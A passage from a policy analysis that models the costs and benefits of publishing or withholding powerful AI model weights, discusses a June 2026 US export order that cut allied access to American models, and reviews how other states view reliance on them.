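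Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries, which means an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 17 months. Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher. The gain from publication after *t* years is:

gain = usefulness of the model × e^(−rate × *t*)

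The exponential term is the chance that a group would still have no substitute by then. After one year it is 39 per cent for adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders, so publication helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. After two years the figures are 15 and 25 per cent. Opportunists have a rate close to zero, so they gain almost the full usefulness of the model. This is the strongest argument in this framework for withholding.

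Whether publication does more good than harm depends on several other variables, including defensive reach, which is how many different systems the defenders protect. Safeguards can discourage opportunists, but they also get in the way of legitimate work. The model also includes a penalty for irreversibility, because nobody can recall published weights. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost none. Each is best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the range of input values Commey allows. The model therefore cannot settle the argument, but officials can use it to see what they would need to estimate.

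Early access for defenders is useful only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If μ is the rate of deployment, λ the adversaries' rate and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance of success is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This comes to 52 per cent with an average deployment time of six months (μ = 2), the baseline rate for adversaries and a six-month head start. Even an unlimited head start would raise it to only 68 per cent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. In June 2026 American infrastructure operators regained Mythos 5 less than a week before the public regained Fable 5, a head start too short to make much difference.

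Commey's model concerns publication, not export law, which sorts people by nationality. As written, the order of 12 June would have left American criminals with access while taking it from hospitals and software maintainers in allied countries. A hostile state with its own models, or with stolen American ones, would have lost much less. By this measure the order was poorly targeted, though it might still have been worthwhile as an emergency measure if the flaw in the safeguards had been as serious as officials feared.

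### How other states see reliance on American models

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June episode that, for countries without a frontier developer, access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from its allies. They add that the businesses and government users who lost access had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic machines, keep an open-weight model in reserve and share the cost of larger projects with their neighbours. They accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because ordinary security failings still cause most successful break-ins.

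These are the views of two British academics, and there is less evidence of what governments concluded. Some governments were worried before the shutdown, and the French defence ministry had made its agreement with Mistral five months earlier. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries more about permanent dependence than about sudden cut-offs, and sees open-weight models as one of the few ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity.

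The 2025 rule gave close allies such as Britain and Japan reason to think that Washington would treat them as trusted partners. The letter of 12 June removed that reassurance by putting them in the same position as everyone else. A guarantee of access would have to prevent a future commerce secretary from doing this again, perhaps by requiring a period of notice, but the US government would be reluctant to give up its ability to act within a day.

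Customers may respond to export controls by avoiding American products, as American satellite makers know. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of controlled weapons, and a European manufacturer began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, built without the restricted American parts. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to looser rules in 2014. Designing out the American parts took years, but a company that has kept its training examples can switch to another AI model much faster.

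The quality of the alternatives slows the move away from American models. The best models that a state can download and keep are mostly Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that these models are more politically exposed than many people assume. If a ministry adopts one to protect itself against Washington, its American partners may no longer want to connect their systems to its own.
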